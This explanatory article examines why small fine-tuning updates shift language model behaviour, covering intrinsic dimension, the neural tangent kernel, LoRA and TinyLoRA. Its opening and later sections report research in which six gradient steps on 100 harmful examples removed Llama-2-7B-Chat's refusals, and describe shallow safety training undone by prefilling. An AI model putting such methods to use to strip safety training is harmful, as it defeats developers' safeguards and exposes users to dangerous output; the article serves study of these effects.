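# Why small weight updates shift language model behaviour so much

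## What counts as a small update, and what has to be explained

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, reason at length or keep to a persona. A small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot. Meta trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with about seven billion adjustable numbers called weights, to refuse harmful requests, and it answered 1.5% of the 330 harmful requests in a test set. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained it further on 100 examples of harmful requests with answers. After six adjustments of the weights, it answered 87.9% of the test requests.

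The size of this effect and its reach both need explaining. Six small adjustments reversed a behaviour that the developer had deliberately trained in. The change also covered a whole class of requests, though one might expect that fitting seven billion numbers to a hundred examples would make the model memorise those examples and do nothing sensible elsewhere.

### The parts of a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats. The computation runs through a stack of layers, each of which contains matrices of numbers called weights and passes on a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. The final layer turns the last hidden state into one score per possible token, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities.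 Hidden states depend on the text, while the weights change only when someone trains the model.

Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the weights until the model predicts general text well. In each adjustment, called a gradient step, the training program computes how the error would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this process by training the model to predict example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples its own answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more probable. An aligned model is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The weight update is the difference between the weights after fine-tuning and the weights before it.

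A model writes one token at a time and conditions each on everything before it, so someone else can write the first few tokens of its answer and let the model write the rest. This technique, called prefilling, shows how the model would have continued if its answer had begun differently.

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much two models' predictions differ. It is the sum over all possible tokens of p × log₂(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to the same token. Suppose an answer can open only with a refusal or with compliance, and an aligned model gives these openings probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the base model gives each 50%. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If both models give identical probabilities at the twentieth token, the divergence there is zero. A plot of KL divergence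 per token therefore shows where in an answer the two models' predictions differ.

### Seven meanings of "small"

Writers on fine-tuning call an update small for at least seven reasons, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

| Sense | What one counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Few training examples | Requests with answers in the training set | How far the weights move |
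| Few gradient steps | Adjustments of the weights | How large each step is |
| Few free parameters | Numbers that training can set independently | How many weights those numbers move |
| Low rank | Independent directions along which the change to a matrix acts | How strongly it acts along them |
| Small norm | Length of the update as a vector, usually relative to the original weights | Which way the update points |
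| Few bits | Length of the shortest description of the change | How easily training finds it |
| Few output positions | Tokens of the answer whose probabilities shift | What has changed inside the network |

An update can change nearly every weight and still have a tiny norm. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fine-tuned two small models and stored their weights at high precision. At most about one weight in 100,000 did not change. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports the size of the change relative to the original weights in two models of 7 and 32 billion weights. It was about 0.14% after RL, and 0.35% and 0.94% after SFT. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two RL runs, one of which could adjust all the weights of a 14-billion-weight model. No weight in either run moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights around it.

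An update with few free parameters can still change many weights. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) trained only about 200 parameters and used a fixed random projection to spread their effect across the whole network. The resulting model reached 90% of the full fine-tuning score on a paraphrase test.

Any change to a matrix is a sum of independent directions, each with a strength (its singular value). The rank is the number of directions with nonzero strength, and by that count real updates are full rank. Other measures give more weight to the strong directions. Stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the square of the largest. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the strengths, so it falls as they become more uneven. Altaf trained a half-billion-weight model on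 10,000 instruction examples and found that 97% of the possible directions were at least a hundredth as strong as the top one, compared with 99.6% for pure noise. Yet the update's stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The update had a few strong directions and many weak ones, so whether it looks diffuse or concentrated depends on the measure.

Training on a small dataset can still produce a full-rank update. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum with one term per token, and each term has rank one. A hundred answers of 300 tokens each supply 30,000 terms, several times the 4,096 rows of a typical matrix in a seven-billion-weight model.

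An update that changes few weights need not have low rank. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that RL left 82–87% of the weights unchanged in one seven-billion-weight model, while the updates it examined had on average more than 99% of the maximum rank. In Altaf's first runs, which stored the weights in a common low-precision format, 77–98% of the weights never changed because rounding erased any movement that was too small. Rounding may also explain part of the sparsity in RL.

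Small changes in the output are a separate matter. In the six-step experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the probabilities of the first few answer tokens shifted far more than those of later tokens, although the training examples covered whole answers.

### How tiny changes add up

Take a single output of the model, f, say the score of a refusing first token minus the score of a compliant one. Write θ₀ for the original weights, Δ for the update and gᵢ for the gradient of f with respect to weight i. For a small enough update, calculus gives

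f(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + … + gₙΔₙ

Each product may be tiny, but there are seven billion of them. Suppose all the gradients have the same magnitude and every weight moves by the same small amount. If each weight moves in the direction of its gradient's sign, all seven billion terms add up. If the directions are random, most terms cancel, and the typical total is smaller by a factor of the square root of seven billion, about 84,000, even though the update has the same norm. Real gradients are uneven, which lowers the factor, but the effect of an update of a given norm still depends on how well it lines up with the gradient.

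Converting scores to probabilities then magnifies the result, because probabilities depend exponentially on scores. If the refusing token's score leads by 4, the odds favour it by about 55 to 1. An update that shifts the difference by 8 towards the other token reverses those odds.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coordinated weight movement from noise by measuring how the time to forget depends on the learning rate. The study pretrained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The training algorithm, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. A weight's displacement therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps under a steady gradient, but only with the square root of that number under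 noise. The number of steps needed to reach a given displacement should then scale with the inverse of the learning rate under a steady gradient, and with the inverse square under noise. The time the models took to stop using the omitted rules scaled as expected for a steady gradient. The hidden states that represented those rules took orders of magnitude more steps to decay, and that time scaled as expected for noise. In this toy setting, the coordinated part of the update changed the models' behaviour but left the underlying representations almost intact.

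The same formula bears on the reach of a hundred examples. A gradient step on example x′ moves the weights along the gradient for x′. The output on another text x then changes in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients,

K(x, x′) = ⟨g(x), g(x′)⟩

This quantity is the neural tangent kernel. When two requests have similar gradients, training on one also shifts the answer to the other, even if logic requires the answers to differ. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, compared the gradients of factual statements with those of their negations in Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-weight model, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.85. An update that makes "Paris" more probable after "The capital of France is" therefore tends to make it more probable after "The capital of France is not" as well.

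### Where the linear approximation holds

Theorists first worked out the kernel for infinitely wide networks with random starting weights. The kernel account of language models begins with *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022). In that paper, training shows kernel behaviour when multiplying the gradient by the weight update predicts the change in output (linearization) and the gradients stay close to their values before training (fixed features). The paper proves that very wide models meet both conditions if a prompt turns the new task into a fill-in-the-blank problem that pretraining has almost solved.

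Malladi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights that fills in masked words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. Eight tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour. On the sentiment test SST-2, with 16 examples per label, ordinary fine-tuning reached 89.0% and the kernel method 88.3%. On TREC, where the model classifies questions by type, they reached 80.3% and 56.0%. TREC and four other tasks (MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA) consistently failed to show kernel behaviour. The researchers suspect the prompts were the cause, since the one for TREC was a bare colon and some of the others produced ungrammatical sentences. Their test for linearity was generous, as a task passed if the linearized model recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

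Later tests on larger models mostly support the claim, though each covers only part of it. The cleanest test is also by Chang and colleagues, who moved the weights of one layer of Qwen3-4B along the gradient for a factual answer and compared the predicted change in the answer's score with the real change. The predicted and real changes agreed almost perfectly up to a step size of 0.001. The real change was about 89% of the prediction at 0.01 and 21% at 0.1, where the prediction was nearly useless. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) likewise reports first-order errors of only 0.0008 to 0.018 on sentiment and coin-flip tasks, for three models with 7 to 13 billion weights.

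Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tested the other condition, fixed features. They tracked the kernel through fine-tuning in four models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights. It changed in size but hardly in direction. Its cosine similarity to the starting kernel mostly stayed above 0.99, and above 0.985 even when training could change every weight. But if all the examples share one large component, the cosine stays high whatever happens to the rest.

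Researchers can also push training towards the linear regime. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. On a grammar test with RoBERTa-base, a moderate penalty cut the gap between the real and the linearized model from 1.47 to 1.12 and left accuracy at about 80%. On SST-2, the same penalty also narrowed the gap, but weaker ones widened it.

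The clearest limit on the linear approximation comes from Luo and colleagues, whose linearized model matched the full model's timing only for the lowest level of the grammar, where a token depends on its immediate neighbour. For rules that span longer stretches of text, the assumptions behind the linear argument fail, and nobody has yet explained why its predicted timing still fits. None of these tests involved refusal or persona, so the linear approximation is a plausible but still untested explanation of the six-step result.

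### Four explanations and two tests

Even where it holds, the approximation does not settle why pretraining leaves a network in a state from which so little training reaches a new behaviour. Researchers have offered four explanations:

- Fine-tuning needs few free dimensions, because even a small random subspace of the weights contains a good solution.
- Low-rank updates are enough, as in LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which writes the change to each matrix as the product of two thin ones.
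- The pretrained model already holds the behaviour, and the update merely selects it.
- Safety training is shallow: it changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few output tokens, so a small change there undoes it.

These may be the same explanation in different terms, and two tests can help show whether they are. In the first, an experimenter supplies the start of the answer, which is called prefilling. If safety training acts mainly on the opening tokens, an aligned model should then continue much as its base model would. In the second, an experimenter fine-tunes the model on new data while holding the probabilities of the first tokens fixed. If refusals depend on those tokens alone, they should survive the fine-tuning.

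## Explanation one: fine-tuning needs few free dimensions

A model with billions of weights may need to satisfy only a few conditions to learn a new task. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) called the number of such conditions the intrinsic dimension of a problem. Their toy example has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. Weights that satisfy these ten conditions can still move in 990 independent directions without breaking any of them, so the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10.

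Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the idea to fine-tuning. In their view, pretraining teaches a model to compress language tasks in general, including tasks it has never seen. On this account, the better the pretrained model, the less fine-tuning has to add to specify a particular task, which is why a small update has a large effect.

### How to measure the dimension

Nobody can count the conditions in a real network by algebra, so Li and colleagues estimated the number by experiment. They froze the starting weights θ₀, a list of D numbers, and drew a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, which they also froze. They then trained only a short list z of d numbers and computed the weights from it:

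θ = θ₀ + Pz

The list z starts at zero, so training begins from the original network. Changing any number in z moves all the weights at once, in fixed random proportions. The experimenter repeats the training with larger values of d and records the first value at which the network performs well enough.

"Well enough" means 90% of the score that ordinary training reaches, and the smallest d that achieves it is called d90. Li and colleagues first tried requiring the full score, but the estimates varied too much. Matching a well-tuned network could take almost D dimensions, while on other problems the restriction slightly improved the score, which lowered the estimate.

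A network with 199,210 weights that classified handwritten digits had a d90 of about 750. Across 20 such networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33, so the extra weights mostly added redundancy. Li and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the 50,000 training images, so that the network could only memorise them. A network design that needed 750 dimensions for the true labels needed 190,000 for the shuffled ones. d90 therefore depends on how regular the data are, and hardly at all on the size of the network.

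### Why a random subspace can contain a solution

Surprisingly, a subspace chosen at random can contain a good set of weights. Suppose the only requirement on a network's weights is that they sum to 1, and they currently sum to 5. If the entries of a random direction sum to −2, moving two steps along it brings the total to 5 + 2 × (−2) = 1. However many weights there are, it is enough to adjust one number, the distance moved. This fails only if the direction's entries sum to exactly zero, which has probability zero.

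With three weights, the solutions to this problem form a plane, and a random line almost always crosses it. If the solutions formed a line instead, a random line would almost always miss it, but a random plane would cross it. For a random subspace to cross a flat solution set, their dimensions must add up to at least D. If the solution set has 990 dimensions in a 1,000-dimensional space, the subspace needs at least 10.

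In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) formalized this picture by defining the intrinsic dimension of a solution set as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set with probability one. They also proved that this definition is too strict for bounded sets. A random plane can always pass to one side of a bounded set, so the definition assigns the set the full dimension D, however large the set is. They suggest allowing a small probability of failure, or accepting weights that come close to a solution, as the 90% rule does.

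Whether a plane hits a bounded set depends on how large the set looks from the starting point. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, compare it to looking up at the night sky in a random direction and hoping to see the moon, which is easier the closer one is to the moon. They trained image classifiers with about 20,000 to 270,000 weights in random subspaces, several times at each dimension. The share of runs that reached a given accuracy jumped from near zero to near one as d passed a threshold. Their theory puts the threshold at

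d* = D − w²

Here w is the Gaussian width of the set of good weights after projection onto a unit sphere around the starting weights. It measures the set's average extent over random directions, and its square serves as the set's effective dimension. By the theorem behind the formula, subspaces with fewer dimensions than the formula gives almost certainly miss the set. The guarantee for larger subspaces is weaker, because it says only that they hit the set's convex hull, which is the set with its hollows filled in.

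A bowl-shaped loss shows how the formula works. Good weights then fill an ellipsoid around the minimum, long in the directions where the loss rises slowly and short where it rises steeply. If the ellipsoid has radius rᵢ in direction i and training starts at distance R from the minimum, Larsen and colleagues estimate that w² is at least about

r₁²/(R² + r₁²) + r₂²/(R² + r₂²) + … + r_D²/(R² + r_D²)

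A direction with a radius much longer than R adds almost 1 to this sum, and one with a much shorter radius adds almost nothing. For example, if a model has 1,000 weights, and 990 of the radii are 10R and the other ten are 0.1R, the sum is about 980, so a random subspace of about 20 dimensions should be enough. If training starts at half the distance, the sum rises to about 988 and the subspace should need only about 12 dimensions.

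Larsen and colleagues saw the same effect in experiments where they trained the whole network for 4, 8 or 16 steps before confining it to a random subspace. For high target accuracies, longer preliminary training lowered the threshold. Pretraining a language model could work in the same way on a far larger scale, by bringing the weights close to good solutions for many tasks at once, though this extrapolates from small image networks. If it does, d90 should fall as pretraining goes on, which Aghajanyan and colleagues had already observed.

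### The measurements on language models

Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and the older, similar BERT family on two main tasks. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training pairs, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. In QQP, which has about 363,000, it does this for two questions. For each model and task, they did 100 training runs with d between 10 and 10,000, and tried four learning rates each time. The d numbers also set the new output layer, which turns a hidden state into a yes or no.

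An ordinary random matrix would have needed too much memory. For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, a matrix with 1,000 columns would take up 1.42 terabytes. The experiments used the Fastfood transform, which gets nearly the same effect from a series of operations that need little computation: random sign flips, a fixed mixing step, a random shuffle, random rescaling and a second mixing step. A computer can regenerate the whole transform from a random seed.

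They also tried a version that takes account of layers, since different layers of a language model do different work. In a model with m layers, m of the d trainable numbers become scale factors, one per layer, and the remaining d − m pass through the random projection. The weights of layer i are then

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ (Pz)ᵢ

where λᵢ is that layer's scale factor. Training can thus enlarge the change in layers that matter for the task and shrink it elsewhere, while the total number of free parameters remains d.

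| Model | MRPC, layer-scaled | MRPC, plain | QQP, layer-scaled | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

QQP has about a hundred times as many training pairs as MRPC, but RoBERTa-Large needed less than four times as many dimensions for QQP, and RoBERTa-Base with layer scaling needed no more than it did for MRPC. The number of dimensions needed therefore does not grow in proportion to the amount of training data. These values are upper limits, because they come from one kind of random projection and a better choice of subspace could need fewer dimensions.

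To track d90 during pretraining, the researchers trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured d90 on six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily on all six, although pretraining used no data from them. Tasks that are hard for such models, like the adversarial reasoning test ANLI, had a higher d90 throughout than easy ones, like classifying restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The target for d90 is 90% of the full fine-tuning score, and checkpoints with a lower d90 also had higher scores. Later checkpoints therefore reached a higher target with fewer dimensions, so an easier target cannot explain the fall.

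The evidence on model size is weaker. Across a wide range of published models, those with more weights tended to have a lower d90 on MRPC and the other datasets. But these models also differed in training data and method, and among those with about 100 million weights, the pretraining method made a large difference to d90. Aghajanyan and colleagues lacked the resources to run a cleaner experiment that trained one kind of model at many sizes.

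### How high a bar is 90%?

About 68% of the sentence pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" is right 68% of the time. Aghajanyan and colleagues explain their rule with an example in which full fine-tuning reaches 85%, so the target for a "90% solution" is 0.9 × 85% = 76.5%. That is 8.5 points better than always answering "yes", or half the 17-point improvement from full fine-tuning.

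In general, if full fine-tuning reaches accuracy a and the constant answer reaches c, the rule demands this share of the improvement:

(0.9a − c) / (a − c)

The test is somewhat stricter for a stronger model. With a full score of 90%, the share is 13 points out of 22, or 59%. For QQP, where about 63% of the pairs belong to the larger class, it would be 67%. For the handwritten digits, with ten classes of roughly equal size and a full score near 100%, it is 89%. So the 207 dimensions for MRPC and the 750 for digits are measured against different standards, and the MRPC standard is easier to meet.

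Li and colleagues recognised that the 90% threshold might be low enough for an ordinary small network with 750 weights to reach too. To test this, they trained 1,000 small networks of random shape. Among fully connected networks, the subspace method needed fewer trainable numbers than the small networks at most levels of accuracy. Among convolutional networks, which suit images better, the gap was narrower and sometimes almost vanished.

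The low-dimensional effect is still real, since training a few hundred numbers moved RoBERTa-Large well past the score it would get by always giving the same answer. But "90% of full performance" is not the same as "90% of what fine-tuning adds".

### What few dimensions guarantee about new data

A model with few free parameters cannot memorise much, which is why this explanation also bears on the reach of small training sets. Aghajanyan and colleagues proved a bound for models trained inside a subspace. With d free parameters and m training examples, with high probability,

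error on new data ≤ error on the training data + O(√(d/m))

The notation O(…) omits a constant, so the formula gives no percentage, but it does show how much the size of d matters. For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, √(207/3,700) is about 0.24. If d were all 355 million weights, the root would be about 310, which is useless as a limit because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The bound does not cover ordinary fine-tuning, where training can adjust every weight. Even when a good solution exists in a small subspace, unrestricted training may not find one equally simple. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to later work. The bound also assumes that the new data come from the same source as the training data. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples undid the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat, but that training adjusted all the weights, so the bound guarantees nothing about it.

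### Thirteen parameters for mathematics

The most extreme recent result in this line comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They moved from classifying sentences to solving mathematics problems, and from SFT to RL. Their method, TinyLoRA, is a much smaller relative of the low-rank method LoRA. It changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

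The matrices U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of W, usually the top two. Each Pᵢ is a small random matrix that never changes. Training sets only the numbers v₁ to v_u, and several weight matrices can share them. With one number for each adapted matrix, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, would have 196 trained numbers. If all the matrices share the same numbers, the total can be as low as one.

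TinyLoRA's subspace is only partly random, because it follows directions that pretraining has already made strong, so its figure of 13 is not a d90 as Li and colleagues define it. Larsen and colleagues found that a well-chosen subspace can do far better than a random one. When they built the subspace for their image classifiers from the path of an earlier full training run, 20 to 60 dimensions were enough for full accuracy.

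Morris and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model already trained to follow instructions, on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. RL raised accuracy from a stated baseline of 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters, and to 95% by training 120. SFT reached 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

They attribute the difference between SFT and RL to what the model has to absorb. In SFT, that includes the incidental wording of the example answers. In their RL runs, the only feedback was whether the model's own answer was right, which is at most one bit per answer. Features that lead to correct answers recur across samples, so their effects add up, while the effects of other features cancel out.

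But the two methods also differed in their training text. SFT used answers from the dataset, whereas RL used text the model had written itself. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, partly separated these factors. They trained a large adapter by RL, then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to match the first model's token probabilities on answers the TinyLoRA model had written. On mathematics, this gave rewards 10% higher on average than direct RL with TinyLoRA for the same number of steps. A dense token-by-token signal can evidently work in a tiny update, and the source of the training text may matter more than the choice between imitation and reward.

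#### How large was the gain?

The size of the gain depends on which baseline is used. Morris and colleagues report that untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 76% on GSM8K in their text, but 88.2% in their main results table. Training 13 parameters adds 15 points to the first figure. In a separate run in the table, trained on harder problems, 13 parameters reach 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points over the second. The baseline also affects whether SFT appears to help, because its 83% is 7 points above the lower figure and about 5 below the higher one.

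A later replication suggests where the higher figure may come from. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) measured the base model Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction training, at 88.0% on GSM8K and 64.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. These scores are close to the 88.2% and 64.6% that the table lists for the Instruct model. Morris and colleagues took the table's baselines from an earlier project that trained base models, so the row may be mislabelled.

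If so, the other gains in the table also need careful interpretation. The average over six mathematics tests rises from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 55.2% with full training, so training 13 parameters would achieve about two-thirds of the gain from full training. But if the trained model started from the Instruct version and the baseline belongs to the base model, some of that rise comes from Alibaba's instruction training. Kulkarni and colleagues found little room for improvement in the Instruct model, where even LoRA with tens of millions of parameters added only 2.9 points on MATH-500.

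How a model selects tokens also matters. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Kulkarni and colleagues trained the base model with 256 TinyLoRA parameters and tested it with both methods.

| Qwen2.5-7B with 256 parameters | Before training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, sampled | 64.9% | 15.6 |
| GSM8K, greedy | 88.0% | 0.2 |
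| MATH-500, sampled | 43.5% | 16.9 |
| MATH-500, greedy | 64.0% | 3.1 |

On GSM8K, then, the update made the model match the quality of its preferred answers more reliably when tokens are drawn at random, but it did not improve those preferred answers. This does not hold for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version with extra pretraining on mathematics, which gained 30.5 points on GSM8K when sampled and still gained 11.3 with greedy decoding.

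#### Which models respond

Morris and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen2.5-Instruct family needed fewer parameters, in absolute number, to reach 95% of their best score. A replication by Kulkarni and colleagues, with cleaner baselines, supports the trend. They trained two base models on the same mathematics problems, using four trainable parameters for each model. The sampled score on MATH-500 rose by 7.5 points in the model with 7 billion weights and by 0.7 points in the one with 1.5 billion. Two model sizes give only limited evidence of a trend, but the direction agrees with what Aghajanyan and colleagues had seen in older models.

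The number of trained parameters needed varies at least as much between model families as between model sizes. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen models need about a tenth as many as Meta's Llama models for the same performance. Llama hardly improved with fewer than five. Kulkarni and colleagues likewise found that Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models of 7 to 8 billion weights gained at most 1.9 points with up to four trained parameters.

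One possible reason is that RL got too little training signal. The three weaker models solved only 1–3% of their training problems, so in most groups of four sampled answers all four were wrong, and such groups give this form of RL no gradient. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore also searched the space without gradients, by trying out parameter settings and modelling which ones scored well. On Qwen2.5-7B with four parameters, this search gained 10.3 points on MATH-500, compared with 6.9 for RL. On Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek it did no better than RL. Since two such different methods failed on those models, the more likely explanation is that these small subspaces contain few good solutions for them.

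It is unclear why they should contain more for Qwen. Morris and colleagues point to reports that Qwen may have met similar problems, or even the test problems, during pretraining. If so, a small update would only have to bring out answers the model had already seen. Extra pretraining on mathematical text does not seem to be enough, because DeepSeek-Math-7B also had it and its scores barely changed. Qwen may still have seen material closer to the tests. Nobody has yet tested this decisively by pretraining two otherwise identical models, one with problems like those in the tests and one without, and comparing how many parameters each needs.

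Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. Zhu and colleagues have since used TinyLoRA on Qwen3.5-4B for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and the small adapters kept 84–97% of the accuracy of the large ones. They also calculated a guaranteed accuracy on new problems, which Aghajanyan and colleagues couldn't do because their guarantee contained an unknown constant. In each field, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's accuracy, by 9–51%. As before, the guarantee doesn't hold if the new problems come from a different source. The experiment also used another Qwen model, so it doesn't show whether the result holds for other model families.

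### What a count of dimensions leaves out

Most of this evidence comes from classification tasks and problems with checkable answers. None of these experiments measured how many dimensions it takes to remove a refusal or install a persona, so the explanation extends to those behaviours only by analogy.

Even with a precise count, we would know little about what an update does inside the model. In Li and colleagues' method, every trained number moves all the weights in random proportions. A new random matrix would produce quite different numbers but about the same score, so no single number has a meaning of its own. Morris and colleagues suspect that the knowledge needed for GSM8K is already in the model and that training changes only the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer. The number 13 is consistent with that theory, but equally with a small change to how the model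 calculates.

Kulkarni and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's GSM8K score under greedy decoding by 27 points, from 41.5%, by training two parameters. Before training, many of the model's answers had ended by repeating the same text until they reached the length limit, and part of the gain came from stopping this repetition. The researchers learned this by reading the answers, and could not have learned it from the number of parameters.

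## Explanation two: low-rank updates are enough

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) limits the shape of an update, which a count of free parameters does not. It lets training change each weight matrix along only a few directions, yet on many tasks it works as well as full fine-tuning, in which every weight can move freely. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021). Aghajanyan and colleagues had found that fine-tuning needs few dimensions, and Hu's team guessed that the change to each matrix might also have a low rank.

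### How LoRA works

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x, such as a hidden state, into an output vector Wx. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which are the only parts that training changes:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then B has 4,096 rows and r columns, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and their product has a rank of at most r. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the output becomes

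W′x = Wx + b(a·x)

The number a·x measures how far the input x points along a, and the update adds that multiple of b to the output. A rank-1 update therefore responds to one feature of the input and changes the output only along b. A rank-r update is the sum of r such updates.

The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million. A rank-1 update has 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 numbers to train, and each additional rank adds another 8,192. A rank-16 update therefore has 131,072, less than 1% of the full matrix. At rank 2,048, the update has as many numbers to train as the full matrix.

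Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. Most implementations also multiply BA by α/r, where α is a constant the experimenter sets. Only the change has to have a low rank, and the survey *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) points out that the adapted matrix W + BA may still have full rank.

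### A small update with a large effect

Suppose the entries of this matrix W are independent and random, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is then about 0.02 × 4,096 = 82. But an input of length 1 produces an output of length only about 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.3. The norm is much larger because it combines W's effect in all 4,096 directions, while a single input points in only one direction.

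A rank-1 update in which a and b both have length 1 has a norm of 1, about 1.2% of the norm of W. But for an input x of length 1 that points along a, a·x equals 1, so the update adds a vector of length 1 to an output of length 1.3.

The same update would barely change the output for a random input, because a·x would typically be about 1/64. Random noise with a norm of 1, spread over all 16.8 million entries, would also add a vector of length only about 1/64 to the output for any input. Concentrating the change in one direction makes its effect 64 times as large for inputs aligned with that direction. Training tends to produce this alignment because the gradient moves a along the inputs in the training examples.

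Real weights are not independent random numbers, and later layers may amplify or dampen what an update adds. The example shows only that an update with a tiny relative norm can change the output a lot.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Writers on LoRA often run together three claims:

- **A low-rank update suffices.** Some update of low rank produces the new behaviour.
- **Ordinary updates are low-rank.** Full fine-tuning arrives at a low-rank update without being forced to.
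- **The behaviour is low-dimensional.** Setting a few free numbers is enough to produce it.

A low-rank update can be enough to produce a behaviour even if the update found by training has full rank. If a rank-1 update produces the behaviour, adding a little random noise to every weight gives a full-rank update with almost the same effect.

Low rank also differs from low dimension. In the random projections of Li and colleagues, a single free number can produce a full-rank change, whereas a rank-1 update to every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, has about three million free numbers. The evidence for the third claim therefore comes mainly from the d90 measurements and TinyLoRA. Experiments that vary LoRA's rank test the first claim, and measurements of unrestricted updates test the second.

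### Where a low-rank update suffices

Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights and matrices 12,288 numbers wide. They adapted only its attention matrices, which control how information moves between tokens. Each layer has four, called query, key, value and output. Their tests included WikiSQL, in which the model turns a question into a database query, and MultiNLI, in which it judges whether one sentence follows from another.

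| Task and adapted matrices | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL, query only | 68.8% | 70.5% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| WikiSQL, query and value | 73.4% | 73.7% | 73.8% | 73.5% |
| WikiSQL, all four | 74.1% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| MultiNLI, query and value | 91.3% | 91.3% | 91.6% | 91.4% |

Full fine-tuning reached 73.8% on WikiSQL and 89.5% on MultiNLI. Raising the rank from 1 to 64 made almost no difference, but the choice of matrices mattered a good deal. On WikiSQL, rank-1 updates to all four attention matrices beat rank-64 updates to the query matrices alone by four points. Hu's team also compared the directions learned at rank 8 and at rank 64. Only the strongest direction clearly appeared at both ranks, and the team suspected that the others were mostly noise.

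They did not expect a small rank to work everywhere. They wrote that retraining the whole model could certainly do better if the new task were in a language the model had not seen in pretraining.

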